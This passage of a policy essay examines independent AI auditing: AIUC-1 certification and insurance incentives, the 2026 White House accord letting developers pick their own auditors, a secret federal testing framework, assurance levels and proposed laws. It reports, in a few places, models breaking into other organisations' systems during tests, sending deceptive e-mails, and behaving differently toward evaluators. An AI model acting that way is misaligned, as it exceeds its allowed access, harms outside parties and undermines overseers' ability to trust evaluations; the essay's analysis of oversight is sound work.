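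Adding AIUC-1 could help, because an auditor who copies a template cannot also copy the results of an attack on a particular agent. This makes AIUC's tests the hardest part of the package to fake, but it also makes the buyer more dependent on AIUC. The word "independent" calls for some caution too, because the client still chooses its auditor, as AI companies do under the White House accord of 2026, and AIUC has a financial interest in how many agents pass.

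### Following the payments

AIUC publishes no list price, and the terms of its contracts with insurers are mostly private. The table combines what AIUC, Mindgard and Zeltser describe with how such insurance usually works.

| Payment | Who pays | Who receives it | What the recipient gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | The agent's developer | The auditor it chose | Repeat business |
| Testing and certificate | The developer, presumably | AIUC | More certificates |
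| Premium | The developer, if it buys cover | The insurer, with a commission for AIUC | More policies |
| Profit-related commission, if any | The insurer | AIUC | Fewer claims |
| Claim | The insurer | The developer, or the person it harmed | Generous cover |

Only one of the payments to AIUC rises when agents do less harm. Zeltser reports that AIUC's founders argue insurance disciplines their testing because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. That seems to overstate AIUC's exposure, based on Mindgard's account. Mindgard, citing media reports, describes AIUC as an underwriting agent that designs and prices policies, while a licensed insurer such as Beazley carries the losses. AIUC would then earn a commission, part of which may rise when the insurer pays fewer claims.

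The policy for ElevenLabs covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). A customer of a retailer that uses an insured developer's chatbot would not normally hold such a policy. If the chatbot leaked the customer's address, the customer would have to claim against the retailer, the retailer against the developer, and the developer on its insurance. Insurance money would reach the customer only if the loss fell within the policy's terms and limit.

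### When a strict test pays

Suppose a certifier charges $20,000 to certify an AI agent and $40,000 to insure it. A sound agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a weak one has a 10% chance. The certifier therefore expects to pay $10,000 a year in claims for a sound agent and $100,000 for a weak one, but it charges the same premium for both because only a strict test can distinguish them.

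Let $F$ be the certificate fee, $P$ the premium, $C$ the expected claims and $k$ the share of premiums and claims that the certifier keeps. Passing an agent earns it

$$F + k(P-C).$$

For a weak agent, this comes to $20,000 minus $60,000 times $k$, so the certifier gains from catching weak agents only if it keeps more than a third of the risk.

| Arrangement | $k$ | Gain from passing a weak agent |
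|---|---|---|
| The certifier keeps all premiums and claims | 100% | −$40,000 |
| The policy excludes half the losses | 50% | −$10,000 |
| The policy pays at most $250,000 | 25% | +$5,000 |
| Other insurers take 90% of the risk (reinsurance) | 10% | +$14,000 |
| The developer buys no insurance | 0% | +$20,000 |

In each row, the premium falls in proportion to the cover. The last row may matter most for AIUC-1, because Mindgard describes insurance as an optional purchase after certification. If most certified companies don't buy it, AIUC risks only its reputation on most of its certificates.

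An underwriting agent's position is different again. If it received 15% of the premium and 20% of the underwriting profit, passing the weak AI agent would earn it the $20,000 fee and $6,000 in commission but lose it $12,000 in profit share, leaving it $14,000 better off. AIUC's real terms could be better or worse, and it could settle much of the argument by publishing them.

Even an insurer that keeps all the risk wants an accurate test rather than the strictest possible one. Turning away a sound agent would cost the certifier in the example $50,000, more than it saves by catching a weak one. If a test measures risk well, the insurer might prefer to insure the weak agent for $120,000 rather than refuse it. That would be a mixed result for the retailer's customers, since the agent would stay in use but its developer would have a good reason to fix it.

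These sums leave out reputation, though a certifier may lose future business if agents it certified fail in public. But credit rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and Zeltser calls them the closest precedent for AIUC. They took payment from the companies they rated, and inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

### Too few claims, and losses too large to insure

Insurance could provide a regular measurement of what AIUC's tests missed, which most of the bodies in the earlier cases lack. Every claim on a certified agent is evidence about the test. If agents with better scores later caused fewer losses, AIUC would have evidence of assurance quality, and it could drop tests whose scores didn't predict losses. Fire insurers built up this kind of knowledge over decades from many fires.

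AIUC has had little time to do so. The ElevenLabs policy, which TBPN Digest calls the first of its kind, dates from February 2026. If 30 similar agents went a year without a claim, the true rate could still be as high as about 9.5% a year. That is nearly the rate of the weak agents in the example, so an insurer could not tell whether it was insuring good agents or had been lucky. Agents also change faster than lamp sockets did, so last year's claims may come from a model that nobody uses any more. Adverse selection makes the problem worse if the developers who expect trouble are the most eager to buy cover.

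Losses from AI may also occur together, because a new jailbreak could work on every agent built on the same model, whereas a warehouse fire rarely spreads to another city. AIUC urged the Financial Stability Board to have institutions monitor their dependence on common models and providers, and warned that relying on a few testers or methods could produce "correlated false confidence". That warning would also apply to AIUC-1 if it became the dominant standard.

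Insurance does the least to encourage safety where the harm could be greatest. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, under a policy that pays at most $1 million. The expected harm each year is $10,000 from the ordinary loss and $1 million from the disaster, but the insurer expects to pay $10,000 for the ordinary loss and only $1,000 for the disaster. It therefore has reason to spend ten times as much on preventing the ordinary loss, even though the disaster's expected harm is a hundred times as large. AIUC-1 has the same emphasis. It calls for quarterly tests for hallucinations but lets companies "implement or document" guardrails against help with weapons. This may reflect a judgment that few customer-service agents could help anyone build a weapon, but an insurer's financial stake would not create pressure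 to examine that risk more closely.

### One company in several roles

The security researcher Zack Korman, whose criticism Zeltser and Mindgard both report, sees a conflict of interest at every step from writing the standard to selling the insurance. One advantage of combining the roles is that the people who see the insurance claims can change the tests quickly, and AIUC revises its standard every quarter. UL's founders kept the roles further apart. Several insurers paid for one laboratory, which earned no commission on their policies.

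AIUC could move closer to that arrangement without giving up its standard. The insurers that bear the losses could choose and pay the testers, at least for the agents they cover, and AIUC could stop preparing clients for tests it runs itself. It could also state on each certificate whether the agent is insured, for how much and against what. A buyer who saw a $1 million policy covering leaked addresses would know that an insurer had risked money on the test result.

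## The White House accord of 2026: AI companies choose their own auditors

A company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate must choose an auditor that AIUC has accredited. The leading AI developers face no such limit under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each promised to have an outsider of its own choosing assess its safety controls.

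Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got into other organisations' systems during tests.

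### Four commitments and their dates

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". None of the layers had a deadline until 3 December, when the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

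| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop them from entering other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent assessment of whether the controls work as intended | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
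| Board committee | To have independent directors review the reports and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission. But the commission has penalised TRUSTe for skipping reviews it had promised, and could perhaps bring a similar case against a developer that advertised an independent audit and never had one. It would struggle to show that a developer had broken the accord, because the promises are so loose.

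The signatories and the administration disagree about how much the accord settles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. The accord's December dates are a strength, since many voluntary pledges never get dates. The task force also put some pressure on the companies in October, when it told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

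### Controls that work as intended

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so a weak control that works as designed would pass.

Suppose a developer requires staff to review one in every 1,000 test runs, picked at random, for signs that a model has reached the open internet. In 100,000 runs, the model reaches it five times. The chance that staff review at least one of those five runs is about 0.5%. An auditor could check the records, confirm that staff reviewed every run they were supposed to, and truthfully report that the control was operating as intended.

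The accord also allows an "auditor or evaluator", which can be very different jobs. An accounting firm might read logs and interview managers, while a red team would try to get the model to break out. Either would satisfy the commitment, so a company can comply without anyone outside it attacking its models. The White House's December statement makes the requirement less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes it as calling for an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds like more than checking controls.

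The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards. An auditor that starts in December may help write the standards it will later audit against. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually solve this problem, but then the six companies under audit would be writing the criteria.

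None of the four commitments calls for publication. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, which can act on bad news but has no duty to tell customers. If the retailer's chatbot runs on one of these models, the retailer might learn only that an audit took place.

### A criticism from a firm that sells audits

Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and reports that state what the assessor left out.

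Schellman would profit from several of these rules, and the article discloses that the company sells such services. Minimum qualifications would favour firms that already hold accreditations over small research groups, even if those groups know more about how models misbehave.

But anyone can check the accord's wording and see the gap. There is also independent evidence that an assessor's competence matters. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described how one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm involved in the test. This supports Desai's case for qualifications, though not necessarily for the kind that Schellman has. Preventing the mistake would have taken skill at isolating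 a test environment, which an accountant's training doesn't provide. Desai accepts that assessors need both technical and auditing expertise.

Schellman's interest shows more clearly in what Desai's list would not change. The developer would still choose and pay its assessor, as Gujarat's plants did before the reforms that made their audits more truthful. Desai also warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not judge them objectively, but praises the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC as "a promising step". AIUC helps clients prepare for tests that it runs itself, and Schellman earns money from audits against AIUC's standard. So Desai is right about the gap, but is not the best source on how far a remedy should go.

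### A federal testing framework that only companies have read

The federal government had already designed its own process for testing frontier models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to produce a voluntary framework under which developers submit models up to 30 days before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the draft on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Google also attended, and *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts the total at more than ten companies. The White House finalised the framework that month but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

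Outsiders know about the framework mainly from leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models (those whose developers do not release the weights) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using benchmarks that may be classified.

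Like MLCommons, the government has reason to hide its test questions from developers, and questions about nerve gas or cyberattacks could also help criminals. But MLCommons publishes its hazard categories and explains what each grade means, so a buyer can judge what a result is worth. The White House instead showed its rules to companies whose models it may test and withheld them from everyone who might rely on the results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling".

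In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the text published. The framework leaves out models with downloadable weights, which spares their developers the work of a review. Some of these developers would rather be included, because customers may prefer a model that the government appears to have approved.

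The framework may also be less voluntary than it looks. In June the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. After that, a developer will think hard before declining a review. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, made a similar point to Yicai, calling the system one of "soft compliance".

### Four levels of assurance

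If the accord's signatories want to specify how thorough an audit should be, they could start with the January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, which also recommends disclosing auditors' financial ties. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor has more access, works for longer and takes less on trust. The last column below is an inference about what a favourable result could support.

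| Level | Access and duration | What a favourable result could support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited access to a particular system for a fixed period, much like the better outside tests today | A buyer's decision about the version tested |
| 2 | More internal documents and staff, over a longer period and across more of the company | A regulator's or insurer's view of how the company manages risk |
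| 3 | Deeper and more sustained access, with less reliance on what the company says | A decision with severe consequences if the company had hidden something |
| 4 | Continuous access, with checks designed to catch deliberate deception | An international agreement between governments that don't trust each other |

The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top two levels depend on methods that researchers have yet to develop, such as ways to verify what a company's computers are doing without exposing its secrets.

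In the earlier example of the developer that reviews one test run in 1,000, a level 1 auditor would probably test the model and might never learn about the one-in-1,000 rule. A level 2 auditor could interview the staff who review the runs and ask why they look at so few. If the company had deleted the records of the five escapes, only an auditor with its own access to the logs would have a good chance of noticing.

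The levels would make the accord's third commitment much easier to compare across companies. At present, "we hired an external auditor" could describe two weeks of reading or a year of testing. A higher level requires more of the developer, which has to give up staff time, build secure ways to share information and trust outsiders with valuable secrets. This would be hardest for smaller developers.

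The main risk is that buyers will read the level as a grade. The level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, so an unsafe company could undergo a level 2 audit and get a terrible report. If companies advertised "audited at level 2" without the findings, the label would mislead buyers as TRUSTe's seal did. The levels also don't specify who picks the auditor.

### Britain starts with the people who do the checking

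A year before the accord, the British government took up the question of who counts as an auditor. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them.

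The department preferred to begin with individuals, because accrediting a firm requires an agreed standard and standards for AI assurance are still immature. It therefore planned a consortium, which the government has since set up with BCS, to write a code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assessors need from developers. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

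This order makes sense if bad audits mostly come from unskilled assessors. A code of ethics could also give assessors a reason to refuse a client's demands, as it does for doctors and accountants. But CREST has examined individual testers for years, and clients could still buy a narrow test from a well-qualified one. Certifying assessors doesn't change the scope of the audit, the fee or the client's freedom to hire someone else next year.

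An exam will also be hard to write because nobody can yet define the skill it would test. If the consortium introduces the exam too early, candidates will learn whatever is easiest to examine, and checklist drift will begin during training.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei has proposed going further than the accord by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that, under an offer made on 12 September, evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. This would help with scope and publication, and also with repeat testing, because a resident evaluator can see a model change and test it the same week.

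Critics object that evaluators will grow too close to the people they assess. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who join staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, teams with a returning auditor reported only slightly fewer violations, which suggests that the effect is modest. Rotating the evaluators would reduce the risk, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

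Anthropic would also keep the right to redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Amodei ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but an unfavourable finding will often contain proprietary details. Chiodo thinks reserving this right defeats the purpose. That seems too strong, since nobody should publish instructions for a working attack. A third party could decide disputed redactions, and the report could show how much was removed and why.

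Access to documents may not be enough, either. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million files are as useless to them as none. A dispute at OpenAI shows that access to people can be uncertain.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models,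 and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company may have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, but an employer trying to silence critics could give the same reasons. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute involving METR will probably be more careful with the next evaluator who asks a question. This matters under the accord because the developer pays the auditor and also employs most of the witnesses.

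A written agreement could list what staff may tell the auditor, provide a secure channel, and protect anyone who uses it from dismissal. Such rules would have kept sensitive information in that channel if OpenAI's account is correct, and protected the researchers if theirs is.

The models may also behave differently with evaluators. In August the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models adjust their behaviour according to who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to AI company staff tended to be more cautious. An evaluator who tests through an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it does not suspect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that samples of past conversations cannot reveal problems that have yet to occur. An auditor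 would need both samples and adaptive testing.

### Evaluators in the proposed laws

Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would take out of the developers' hands:

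- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The company would choose neither the evaluators nor their employer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so a bad evaluation could stop a launch.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, which would leave evaluators with less to measure a model against. Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge, where the public can question it.

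Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, was more lenient. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. An evaluator's report would rarely meet that test, because red teaming usually finds weaknesses that someone might exploit later. Anthropic said it would rewrite wording that would override some state laws. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training.

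Licensing and government appointment solve different problems. Licensing keeps out unqualified evaluators and lets the regulator revoke a lax evaluator's licence, but a company can still shop around among licence holders. Certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Government appointment prevents companies from shopping around, but the government then has to find the experts. Without a licensing requirement, small research groups could take part, and such groups have run some of the most revealing tests.

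California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments but does not require them to hire any. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

Microsoft did not sign the accord, but it wants more than the signatories promised. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside assessment by qualified third parties. Microsoft also wants governments to build on practices already emerging in industry, which would put some of the developers' own definitions into law.

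Government testers also make mistakes. Nolan reports that during evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive e-mails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. A public body doesn't have to please clients, but it needs the same technical skill as a private one.

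### What each proposal would fix

Another option, suggested by Google's Kent Walker, is an independent body that would verify voluntary audits, with industry backing and federal oversight. A second check would make a lenient audit riskier for the auditor, much as repeat measurements did in Gujarat. The objection is that developers would then support both the auditor and the body that checks it, so the effectiveness of the second check would depend on how strong the federal overseer was.

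Kalkar and colleagues' pooled fund, with a committee to assign evaluators, is the only private arrangement discussed here that would change both who chooses the evaluator and who pays them. Developers could reasonably object that the committee might assign them an evaluator who doesn't understand their systems or who also works for a rival.

| Proposal | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves alone | Main cost |
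|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum qualifications and disclosed conflicts | Unqualified or compromised assessors | Choice of assessor, payment | Accreditation fees; fewer small evaluators |
| AI Assurance Levels | Scope; repeat testing at the higher levels | Choice of assessor, payment | Staff time and secure access |
| Certified professionals, as in the UK roadmap | Poor skills and ethics | Choice of assessor, payment, scope | Years of work on training and exams |
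| Evaluators inside companies | Scope, publication, repeat testing | Payment, unless someone else employs them | Vetting, and the risk of leaked secrets |
| An overseen body that verifies audits | Lenient reports | Choice of assessor, payment | A second review of each audit |
| Pooled fund and assigned evaluators | Choice of assessor, payment | Scope, publication | A levy, and a committee to run it |
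| Mandatory government testing | Choice of assessor, payment | Publication, if results stay secret | Public money, scarce experts and slower releases |

Most of these would take a new law or a new institution, but the signatories could deal with publication almost at once. They have until 31 January 2027 to write their minimum internal standards, which could include promises to name the auditor, publish what the audit covered and what it left out, disclose what else they pay the auditor for, and let the auditor release its findings. Each company would still have picked its own auditor, but the retailer could at least find out whether that auditor had attacked the model behind its chatbot or only read the developer's records.
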